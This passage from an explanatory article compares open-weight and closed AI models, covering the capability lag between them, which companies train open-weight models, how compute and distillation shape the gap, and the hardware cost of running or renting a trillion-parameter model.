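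A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones later catch up. On SemiAnalysis' combined measure, Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but DeepSeek-V3 later came within two points of GPT-4o.

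### Who trains the open-weight models

A lag of three months doesn't mean that a small company could train such a model. Most of the main developers that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists are large or well-funded companies, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on research compute in a year, though Anthropic, one of the leaders, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

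If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be one year behind. If it falls threefold a year, the company should be about two years behind. Actual lags have been shorter. If distillation cuts a tenfold compute disadvantage to threefold, the faster rate gives a lag of just under six months, close to what people observe, but both the rate and the effect of distillation are guesses. The leaders have also used much of their compute for experiments and serving users, so their final training runs may be less than ten times larger than those of the companies behind them.

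Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It expects the gap between Chinese and American developers to persist or widen over the next two or three years, partly because of export controls. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may already be widening. The supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies' decisions. Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and Meta has wavered on openness since its chief executive argued for it in 2024.

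Anyone who wants to repeat a model's training needs its data and code, not only its weights. Groups such as EleutherAI and the American institute Ai2 publish the data and code for their models. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined came with everything needed to reconstruct the training data.

### Running a downloaded model

Running a large model is expensive even when downloading it is free. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which requires at least 35 H100 chips. These come in servers of eight, so a buyer would need five servers. At the 2024 price of $250,000 each, the servers would cost $1.25 million, before electricity and staff. Renting the 40 chips at $2.74 an hour each would cost $960,000 a year. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the servers needed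 to three, with some loss of accuracy.

This expense makes sense for a company that keeps the servers busy or must keep its data on its own premises. Others can pay a hosting company by the token and share the hardware with its other customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, were Chinese open-weight models. This ranking overstates their popularity because most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

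People with less money can run a smaller model. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming GPU. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on such a GPU matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.
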